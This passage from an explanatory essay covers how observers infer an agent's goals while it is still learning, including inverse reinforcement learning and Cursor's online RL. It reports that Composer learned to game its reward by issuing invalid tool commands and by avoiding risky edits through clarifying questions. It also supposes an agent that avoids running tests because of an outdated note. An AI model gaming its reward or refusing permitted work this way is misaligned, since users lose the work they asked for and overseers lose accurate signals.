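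The measurements show that divergence does not necessarily increase over a short conversation. They don't contradict the drift that Arike and colleagues found over tens of thousands of tokens. A small model also differs from GPT-4.1 in many ways unrelated to the customer's goal, and Dongre and colleagues treat the divergence only as a proxy for drift.

A later paper, *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026), replaces fixed reminders with a supervisor, a second model that watches the agent and decides when to step in. The paper uses "goal drift" for cases where a temporary subgoal takes over. In its example, an agent has to identify an actress and then find out something else about her. The agent's first search finds her name, but it runs three more searches on the same film. An untrained supervisor raised scores on seven sets of search questions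 by 1.84 points. One trained by reinforcement learning raised them by 6.66 points, with about one intervention per task. The agent's weights stayed frozen, so all of the improvement came from the supervisor's interventions. The gain doesn't show why the agent kept searching. It may have lost track of the question or overestimated what another search would find.

### Notes kept between tasks

Menon and colleagues' takeover test resembles an agent keeping notes, because in both cases an agent starts work with text that describes earlier behaviour. Notes are shorter than transcripts, so they take less compute to reread, but they leave out much of the evidence.

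Suppose a coding agent runs a company's full set of tests three times and the server crashes once. It could write "do not run the full tests" in its notes, or "three runs, one crash, in March". An agent that later reads the counts can continue the forager's calculation. With a Beta(1,4) prior, it puts the chance of a crash at 2/8, or 25%, and ten further runs without a crash would lower that to 2/18, or 11%. An agent that reads only the instruction has no counts to update and no reason to run the tests again. Even if an engineer repairs the server in April, that agent may avoid the tests indefinitely, as in the hot stove effect.

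Because this avoidance persists across conversations, a user who restarted the agent several times and saw the same refusal might conclude that it came from training. Deleting one line of the file would end the refusal and show that it came from the file instead. If the agent wrote down its reasons, the file is also a more readable record of how it came to behave this way than an animal's brain or a network's weights.

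Notes can also blur the difference between estimates and goals. A note such as "the client prefers short reports" begins as an estimate based on one or two remarks. When the agent reads it a month later, it may look like an instruction, and the agent may follow it even after the client has asked for more detail. Recording who said what, and when, lets the agent treat the note as evidence.

### Learning from users after release

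Developers usually freeze a model's weights when they release it and publish a new version some months later. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, updates some of its models far more often. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing a key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes how the company trains the model on whether programmers accept or reject its suggestions.

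They illustrate the method with a reward of 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion is worth

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

on average, so the model should make it only when p is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 20% chance loses 0.05. Showing nothing is this model's equivalent of staying in the refuge, and the threshold follows from the payoffs as the forager's does. The reward that Cursor actually uses is more complicated and also depends, for example, on the size of the suggestion.

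The model doesn't have to calculate p explicitly. Cursor uses a policy gradient method, in which the model acts partly at random and each action then becomes more or less likely depending on the reward that followed. At an acceptance rate of 25%, there are three rejections for each acceptance, and their penalties cancel its reward (3 × 0.25 = 0.75). Above that rate the model becomes more likely to make similar suggestions, and below it less likely. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain presume that the network learns to represent the chance of acceptance internally, but they leave this to training.

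Each update needs data from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release a version, collect responses and train again. One round took 1.5 to 2 hours in 2025, when the model handled over 400 million requests a day. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the second figure is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed. For instance, if users had accepted 300 of every 1,000 suggestions before, they would now accept about 303 of 790, and rejections would have fallen from 700 to about 487.

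A programmer might say that the new model had become more reserved or less eager to help. It may make fewer suggestions because it has better estimates of what people will accept. But Cursor introduced the reward to discourage unwanted suggestions, so the model's objective probably changed too, and comparing the old and new versions can't separate the two explanations. An individual programmer's responses also explain very little of the change she sees. The model would have made fewer suggestions even if she had accepted every one, because Cursor trains it on all users' responses.

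This kind of learning is also vulnerable to the hot stove effect. When the model makes no suggestion, it doesn't learn whether the user would have welcomed one. Its random behaviour protects against this only while it still occasionally makes each kind of suggestion.

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release an updated version as often as every five hours, after checking it against a set of tests. In a comparison between versions, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. These are the company's own figures, given without margins of error.

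Composer also learned two habits that Cursor hadn't intended. One was issuing invalid commands to tools on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor had been discarding examples that contained these commands, so training never penalised them. The model could have learned this without planning to, because when training makes the usual failed attempts less likely, everything else becomes more likely, including unpenalised actions. Cursor stopped this by counting invalid commands as failures.

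The other habit was harder to recognise. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Suppose a good edit is worth 1, a bad one −1 and a question to the user 0. An edit with a 40% chance of being good is then worth −0.2 on average, so asking a question is better. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking for clarification, and the share of its replies containing edits began to fall steeply. A user would probably have thought it had become more careful about what people wanted.

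The reward function stayed the same while this habit developed. When Cursor noticed that the rate of edits was falling, it changed the reward function, and the rate stabilised. Restoring an earlier copy of the weights would also have removed the habit, but only temporarily, because training on the old reward would have taught it again.

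## Inferring the goal of an agent that is still learning

Cursor could trace Composer's habit of asking questions to its reward function because the company had written that function. Someone who studies an animal, a person or another company's software can usually observe only the behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning is an attempt to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Most of its methods assume that the agent has finished learning, so an agent that is still learning can seem to change its goal when it hasn't.

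### From behaviour back to rewards

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a good policy. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, studied the reverse problem. They assumed a given policy was optimal, described the set of all reward functions that would make it so, and derived three algorithms for finding one. They hoped to use this to teach a machine a skill by example and to find out what a natural system such as an animal is maximising.

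Some of the reward functions that fit an agent's behaviour are always useless. For example, a reward function that gives every outcome 0 makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour. Early methods therefore favoured reward functions under which the observed policy does much better than the alternatives.

This example shows what happens when we assume that a learner is optimal. A food site has a true hazard of 2%. Food is worth 1 and capture is worth −10, so a visit is worth 0.98 − 0.2 = 0.78 on average. As before, the cautious forager has a Beta(1,4) prior. It stays at home for seven days while others feed safely, then visits every day from the eighth day on.

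An observer who knows the true hazard and assumes that the forager knows it too will again misjudge c, the penalty for capture. A visit is worth 0.98 − 0.02c, so the forager's staying away in the first week implies that c is above 49, and its visits from the eighth day imply that c is below 49. No single value fits both periods, so the observer infers that the forager's goal has changed, although c was 10 throughout.

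Many later methods allow for mistakes by assuming that the agent is Boltzmann-rational, which means that it chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(βv), where v is the action's value and β sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. The observer can still infer the wrong goal. With β at 1, the penalty for capture that best fits the forager's behaviour is about 91 after ten days, 49 after fourteen and −6 after twenty-eight, and a negative penalty would make capture pleasant. The inferred penalty depends on how long the observer watches because the model treats the seven days at home as independent mistakes, when a single wrong estimate by the forager caused them all.

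### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Some of the ambiguity in inferred rewards is harmless. If food were worth 2 and capture −20, the forager would behave exactly as it does now, and someone who mistook these rewards for the real ones could still predict or help it just as well.

An observer can resolve other ambiguities by watching the agent in more environments. The agent's choice at one site shows only whether the penalty for capture is above or below some figure. But if a forager that knows the hazards visits every site with a hazard of up to 9% and avoids every site with a hazard of 10% or more, the penalty must lie between 9 and about 10.1.

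*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) points out that observing an agent in more environments doesn't help if the agent makes systematic mistakes. A forager that thinks every hazard is twice as likely as it is will visit only sites where the true hazard is below about 4.5%. An observer who assumes that the forager judges hazards correctly will infer a cost of 21 instead of 10, and will make the same error however many sites the forager chooses between.

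Armstrong and Mindermann divide an agent into a reward function and a planner, which is everything that turns rewards into actions, including any biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy. For any policy and any reward function, some planner would produce that policy from that reward function, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function.

Three odd explanations fit the forager's behaviour perfectly. It may have no goal and simply follow a rule. It may want only to do whatever it does at each moment. Or it may want to be captured, hate food, and always choose the option it values least. In the last case food is worth −1 and capture +10, so a visit is worth 11p − 1, where p is the hazard. At every site, a forager that picks the lower value visits when p is below 1/11, exactly as the ordinary forager does.

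Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simpler explanations makes the problem worse. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Any explanation has to reproduce the whole policy, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. The first two odd explanations consist of that description and a few extra instructions, so they are about as short as an explanation can be. A sensible account, with separate wants and biases, is likely to be longer. Reversing both the rewards and the planner adds almost nothing to the length, so the explanation in which the forager wants to be captured is about as simple as the one in which it doesn't.

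The argument is not a complete proof, because program length depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann have to assume a reasonable one. They therefore call some of their results semi-formal. The odd explanations are sometimes right. Braitenberg's vehicles, for example, have no goal and simply follow their wiring, so an observer who ruled out such explanations in advance would be wrong about them.

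More ordinary explanations can also account for the same behaviour equally well. Each forager below values a visit to the site at −1.2 and stays at home.

| Forager | Estimate of the hazard | Cost of capture | Outcomes it considers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 20% | 10 | All |
| Very averse to capture | 2% | 109 | All |
| Averse to risk | 2% | 10 | The worst tenth |

In Shen and Dayan's study, the timid mice's caution could have come from a pessimistic prior or from risk aversion. Poor planning can also produce cautious behaviour, as when a forager stays at home because it ignores the value of what it would learn by going out.

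### Assumptions that narrow the choice

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about the rewards or the planner, and can't get these assumptions from behaviour. People evidently make such assumptions, since they often agree about when somebody is being irrational.

One approach is to list the likely mistakes and infer them together with the preferences. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for people. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, it uses Bayesian inference to identify biases such as short-sighted planning and a disproportionate preference for immediate rewards. It also shows that assuming random error fails when people make the same mistake repeatedly. If a forager slipped at random on one day in ten, seven slips in a row would have a one-in-ten-million chance, so an observer who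 allowed only for random slips would take the week at home as strong evidence that the forager wants to stay there.

In *Inverse Decision Modeling*, Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) generalise this approach. The observer assumes some features of the agent and infers the rest, which may include biased beliefs and imperfect knowledge of the environment. They accept that the observer has to make some assumptions, but argue that perfect optimality need not be one of them. For example, an observer might assume what doctors are trying to achieve and infer from their decisions how aggressive or flexible each doctor is.

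An observer who assumes that the forager's payoffs stayed fixed will infer from its behaviour that its estimate of the hazard fell, while one who assumes that the estimate stayed at 2% will infer that the payoffs changed. Both explanations fit the eight days equally well, so the observer has to choose between them on other grounds, such as whether the forager could have known that the hazard was 2%.

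An observer can always attribute a constant goal to an ideal reasoner. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) interprets a system by pairing an imagined environment with an event that counts as success. The interpretation fits if the system's behaviour gives the best possible chance that success happens at least once. The paper proves that a fitting interpretation still fits after any further experience, as long as the observer updates the beliefs attributed to the system, so the observer never has to attribute a new goal. Other interpretations will also fit, so this doesn't show that the constant goal is correct. The result can also fail for agents with limited memory.

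The update in the theorem differs slightly from Bayes' rule. For example, a castaway might want only to be noticed by at least one ship. Lighting another fire helps only if no ship has noticed the earlier ones, so he has reason to act as though none had, however likely it is that one has. The observer must therefore attribute to him beliefs that assume he has not yet succeeded. McGregor and colleagues show that another interpretation, which gives each policy the same chance of success as the first, allows ordinary Bayesian updating.

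### Learning as evidence

An observer can learn much more from the same eight days by treating the forager as a learner. Suppose the observer knows that the forager started with a Beta(1,4) prior and has watched seven safe visits. After six of them, the forager's estimate was 1/11 and it stayed at home, so capture must cost at least 10. After the seventh, its estimate was 1/12 and it went out, so capture must cost less than 11. The observer can therefore infer the cost to within one unit from the day the forager's behaviour changed, but could infer only a lower limit if it always stayed at home, or an upper limit if it always went out.

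The accuracy of the inference depends on the assumed prior. If the observer assumes a Beta(1,9) prior, the same behaviour implies a cost between 15 and 16.

In *Learning from a Learner*, Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019) introduced the general problem of recovering rewards from an agent that is still improving. They assume that the learner makes soft policy improvements, in which it works out the value of each action under its current policy and then gives higher-valued actions higher probability. An observer can therefore use the new policy's probabilities to infer how the learner valued its actions under the old policy. These values include future rewards, but the observer has also seen the old policy, so it knows what the learner would have done next and can subtract the future part. This leaves the immediate reward, up to changes that don't affect the best policy.

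Jacq and colleagues tested their approach on agents that used several learning algorithms. They report that an observer trained on the recovered reward could outperform the learner it had watched, in both discrete and continuous tasks. An observer that imitated the learner would also have copied its mistakes.

Many learners don't improve steadily. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, 2020) assumes instead that the learner follows the policy gradient, adjusting its policy in the direction that most increases expected reward. An adjustment in this direction can still reduce expected reward if it is too large.

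A forager with only one adjustable number, θ, shows how this works. It visits with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and each learning step changes θ by

α × p(1 − p) × (value of a visit)

on average, where α is the learning rate. Suppose α is 1, p starts at 10% and the hazard is 2%. The step raises θ by 0.09 × 0.78, or about 0.07, and p rises to about 10.7%. An observer who knows α and sees this change can divide 0.07 by 0.09, recover the value of 0.78 and work out that capture costs 10. The forager still stays at home nine days out of ten, but the direction of the change shows that a visit is worth more than staying in.

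If the observer wrongly thinks α is 2, the same change implies a visit worth 0.39 and a cost of 29.5. The observer also needs precise figures for p. Distinguishing 10% from 10.7% by watching alone would take well over ten thousand days at each stage.

Ramponi and colleagues first consider an observer who sees the policy's parameters and learning rates directly, then one who sees only behaviour and has to estimate both. In both cases the observer must choose a set of features in advance, such as the type of ground the agent is on, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them. The method finds the weights that best explain the learner's updates to its policy. A learner that has reached the best policy stops updating it, so the method gets no more data from it.

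In a small grid with five regions worth −3, −1, −5, 7 and 0, the observer could recover the weights from a single learning step if it had a good estimate of the gradient, but needed several steps if the estimate was poor. The method also recovered the weights from three learners that didn't use policy gradients, including one that used Q-learning. Jacq and colleagues' method failed on the policy-gradient learner and needed more steps for two of the others.

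Ramponi and colleagues then tested their method on two simulated robots, a hopping leg and a reaching arm, ignoring the first ten learning steps because they were too noisy. The method found a useful reward for both robots, though the arm learned more slowly with it than with the true reward. The older method failed on the hopping leg. The comparison is not quite even, because their method used features picked to suit each task, such as the arm's distance from its target, while the older method had to learn its reward with a neural network.

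Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, removed the need for chosen features. Their observer sees a learner's attempts at a task in order and groups them into bundles of 15. It trains one network to imitate the behaviour in each bundle (behaviour cloning), then trains another to find rewards that would explain the change from each clone to the next. Larger bundles give more data for each clone but mix behaviour from more stages of learning. The observer must see every situation and action, and must know the learner's learning rate and that it uses policy gradients. The learning rate must also be small.

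They tested this on a 7-by-7 grid with a goal worth 20 in one corner and penalties of 2 to 5 elsewhere. From 5,000 attempts, the method located the goal and the squares on the best route. A new agent trained on the recovered rewards earned 57.8 on average, about the same as the 57.5 earned by an agent trained on the true ones. The first 750 attempts were enough for the observer to infer the rough shape of the rewards. The average fell to 46.9 when the cloning networks had twice as many hidden units as the learner's own network, so a poor guess about the learner's structure can worsen the result.

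When Sivakumar and colleagues repeated the inference ten times, the recovered rewards varied least in squares the learner had visited often and most in places it had rarely entered, such as the bottom-left corner. This makes the method less useful for studying avoidance, because a learner's fear of a place is hardest to measure once it has stopped going there.

### Watching a learner choose between options

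The same difficulty appears in a simpler problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses between options and an observer sees the choices but not the payoffs. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) proves that how much the learner explores limits the observer's accuracy. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (Petriconi, Menet and Vernade, 2026) gives the limit as an average error of at least 1/(16√N) for an option that the learner tries N times on average, when N is at least 1.

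A good learner soon stops trying bad options. With the usual algorithms, N grows only with the logarithm of the total number of choices, so between the thousandth choice and the millionth, N doubles and the limit falls by only about 29%.

Even so, an observer who knows the algorithm can eventually recover the payoffs. Guo and colleagues show this for learners that estimate each option's payoff, add a bonus that is larger for options they have tried less often, and choose the option with the highest sum. The sums stay roughly equal because each choice reduces the chosen option's bonus. For example, the bonus might be √(2 ln(T)/N), where T is the number of choices so far and N is the number of times the learner has tried that option. If the learner has tried one option 9,900 times and the other 100 times, the bonuses are about 0.04 and 0.43, so its payoff estimate for the first option must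 be about 0.39 higher.

Petriconi and colleagues set out to recover what the learner believes about the payoffs instead of the payoffs themselves. This is a better match for an agent like the cautious forager, whose early behaviour reflects a false belief. They study learners that choose at random but favour an option more when they believe it pays more or are less sure how much it pays. In one version, the learner picks option a with probability

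Φ((μₐ − κ)/σₐ)

where μₐ is its estimate of the payoff, σₐ is its uncertainty, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and κ is a number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The observer can reverse this formula. If the learner picks A 84% of the time and B 16%, its estimate for A is above κ by an amount equal to that estimate's uncertainty, and its estimate for B is below κ by an amount equal to that estimate's uncertainty. If the uncertainties are 0.2 for A and 0.5 for B, the learner believes that A's payoff is 0.7 higher than B's. To calculate the uncertainties, the observer needs to know how uncertain the learner was at the start, how noisy the payoffs are and how often the learner has tried each option.

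The calculation becomes more sensitive to small errors in the preference as the learner settles on one option. With the same uncertainties, a 99.9% preference for A implies a gap of about 2.2, and a 99.99% preference implies about 2.6. An error of 0.09 percentage points therefore changes the inferred gap by about 0.4, whereas near 84% the same error would change it by less than 0.003. For this reason, Petriconi and colleagues measure their method's error only while the learner is still exploring. Their simulations support the analysis.

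In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) study a robot that helps a person who is still learning which options are rewarding. The robot sees the person's choices but not the rewards, and acts on what it infers from those choices. They give conditions under which the robot can help successfully and support them with small experiments. They also find that a person who does better than another when both work alone may do worse when both have the robot's help.

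A person's choices also convey information to a robot that observes them. A person who repeats an option after every reward and switches after every failure plays rather badly, but the robot can infer from each choice whether the previous try was rewarded. After a hundred tries, it can estimate how often an option gives a reward. A person who sticks with the option that has the best average will usually collect more reward without the robot's help, but their choices reveal little about the result of any one try.

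### What an observer can be sure of

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what an observer can guarantee without knowing the learner's algorithm. The observer sees each situation and the learner's action but no rewards, and after every step it predicts the reward function. The paper considers two broad kinds of learner.

A learner's regret over T steps is the reward it would have earned by always taking the best action, minus the reward it did earn:

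regret = T × R(best action) − [R(a₁) + R(a₂) + … + R(a_T)]

A no-regret learner is one whose regret per step shrinks towards zero. If each mistake adds 1 to the learner's regret, and it makes 100 mistakes in its first 10,000 steps and 1,000 in its first million, its regret per step falls from 0.01 to 0.001.

A Boltzmann learner picks each action with a probability proportional to e^(βR̂), where R̂ is its current estimate of the action's reward. Its estimates approach the true rewards fast enough that their average error shrinks to zero. But β stays fixed, so the learner keeps choosing worse actions at a steady rate even when it knows the rewards exactly.

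Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider three problems an observer might face: identifying the best action, predicting how a Boltzmann agent with the true rewards would behave, or recovering the sizes of the rewards. Their answers are the same for simple repeated choices and for tasks in which actions lead to new situations.

| Task | No-regret learner | Boltzmann learner |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the best action | Possible | Open |
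| Predict Boltzmann behaviour | Impossible in general | Open |
| Recover the sizes of the rewards | Impossible in general | Possible under a normalisation assumption |

An observer can identify a no-regret learner's best action by copying the learner's choices. At each step, the observer predicts a reward of 1 for the learner's last action and 0 for every other action. Someone who acted on these predictions would repeat the learner's choices one step late. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, their regret would exceed the learner's by at most 1, because they would have to guess the first action.

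When there are several situations, the observer copies the learner's last action in each one, and the stated bound allows one extra unit of regret per situation. The argument for this bound is brief and seems to hold only if one wrong move does no lasting damage. If the observer's first guess led into an inescapable trap, the observer could lose reward on every later step.

The guarantee also doesn't cover learners that give up on an option too soon. A learner that permanently abandons the better of two options, as in the hot stove effect, loses the same amount on every later step, so it isn't a no-regret learner. An observer who copied it would name the wrong option indefinitely.

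The proof that an observer cannot infer the sizes of the rewards uses a learner that always takes the first action. With two actions, this learner has no regret if both are worth 0.5, and none if the first is worth 1 and the second 0. The observer sees the same behaviour in both cases, so its safest prediction is halfway between them, with the first action worth 0.75 and the second 0.25. That prediction is wrong by 0.25 in either case. The errors add up to 250 after 1,000 steps, and watching for longer never reduces the error per step. Similarly, a forager that always avoids a truly dangerous site reveals little about how much worse it finds capture than hunger.

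This is a worst case, in which the learner happens to start with the best action and never tries the other. It doesn't contradict the more hopeful result of Guo and colleagues, because their observer knows the learner's algorithm and so knows that the learner has to explore.

A Boltzmann learner reveals more about its rewards because it never stops choosing worse actions. The observer counts how often the learner has taken each action so far and finds the rewards that would produce those frequencies, which requires knowing β. The frequencies determine only the differences between rewards, so the observer must also assume a value for the sum of the rewards (the normalisation assumption).

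Suppose β is 1, action A has a reward of 1 and action B has a reward of 0. A learner that knows these rewards chooses A 73.1% of the time. An observer that sees this frequency and knows β calculates a reward difference of ln(0.731/0.269), or about 1. If it also knows that the rewards add up to 1, it infers that they are 1 and 0. If it thought β was 2, it would calculate a difference of 0.5 and infer rewards of 0.75 and 0.25.

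Early learning distorts these figures less as the number of steps grows. If the learner chooses evenly between A and B for its first 200 steps and knows the true rewards from then on, the observer's estimates are about 0.89 and 0.11 after 1,000 steps, and about 0.99 and 0.01 after 10,000.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer's total error has two parts, one from the observer's limited sample of choices and one from the learner's mistaken estimates. If the learner's total error over T steps grows no faster than √T, the observer's grows only slightly faster, so the observer's average error per step shrinks. The sampling part is the larger one.

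The guarantee applies only after the learner has tried every action at least once, and it is weak if the learner rarely takes some of them. With β at 1, a learner takes an action less than 1% of the time if it is 5 units worse than the best one. In tasks with several situations, the error measure gives less weight to those the learner seldom enters and leaves out any in which it has not yet tried every action. An observer could therefore do well by this measure and still know nothing about a situation the learner has always avoided.

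The two open entries in the table rest on conjectures. For simple repeated choices, Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that some method can predict Boltzmann behaviour with a total Kullback–Leibler error that grows no faster than β√(nT), where n is the number of actions. For tasks with several situations, they conjecture a limit of β√T times some polynomial in the numbers of situations and actions. Either result would also give a guarantee about the best action. An observer that recovers the sizes with shrinking error can already identify the best action eventually, so the open question is presumably whether a guarantee can hold when some actions are rare.

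They also leave open whether their limits are the best possible, whether the results extend to rewards that vary at random, and what an observer could gain by influencing the learner as well as watching it. Another task is to find a more realistic model of people, because a Boltzmann learner eventually has to know the value of every action, even those it rarely takes, and few people do.

### What to record in practice

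To judge whether an agent's goal has changed, an observer should record what happened to the agent and in what order, including outcomes it only saw happen to others. A falling estimate of danger is a plausible explanation if the record shows that the forager watched seven safe visits before its first trip, but not if a screen hid the site all week.

The record should also include what the agent could have known. The observer who inferred a penalty above 49 did so by mistakenly assuming that the forager knew the true hazard. The forager could not have learned from a week of safe visits whether the hazard was 2% or 5%.

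A controlled change can then remove some of the remaining ambiguity. Suppose a researcher stages an attack in front of some foragers, before they start visiting, and not in front of others with the same prior. A forager with the prior Beta(a,b) that has seen k attacks in n observations estimates the hazard at (a + k)/(a + b + n). It visits when this is below 1/(1 + c), or in other words when

a + b + n > (a + k)(1 + c).

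Each attack raises the right-hand side by 1 + c, so it delays the first visit by 1 + c observations, whatever the prior. If one attack delays the first visit by 11 observations, the penalty for capture, c, is 10. This holds for both the Beta(1,4) and Beta(10,40) foragers, although the Beta(10,40) forager starts visiting much later.

The researcher can't tell from the delay alone whether a forager is risk-averse or has a larger penalty for capture. A forager that considers only the worst half of outcomes, with a capture penalty of 10, waits 22 observations. So would one that considers all outcomes and has a capture penalty of 21. The researcher could tell them apart by offering a trade without uncertainty, such as fifteen meals for one certain capture. The risk-averse forager should accept, because its penalty is lower, and the other should refuse.

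The calculation also depends on the foragers following Bayes' rule. If they instead follow the error-driven rule from earlier, starting at 20% with a learning rate of 0.1, an attack on the third observation delays the first visit by only 5 observations, and the researcher would infer a cost of 4. The researcher could detect this mistake by staging the attack at different times. A Bayesian forager waits 11 extra observations whether the attack comes on the first, third or seventh observation, while an error-driven forager waits 4, 5 or 7 extra observations, respectively.

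Each animal has only one history, so a researcher has to compare groups and hope that they started out alike. With a software agent, she can save a copy, restart it many times from the same point and vary a single past outcome. The restarts also show how often the agent chooses each action at that point. Petriconi and colleagues' method requires this frequency, which can't be measured from a single run.
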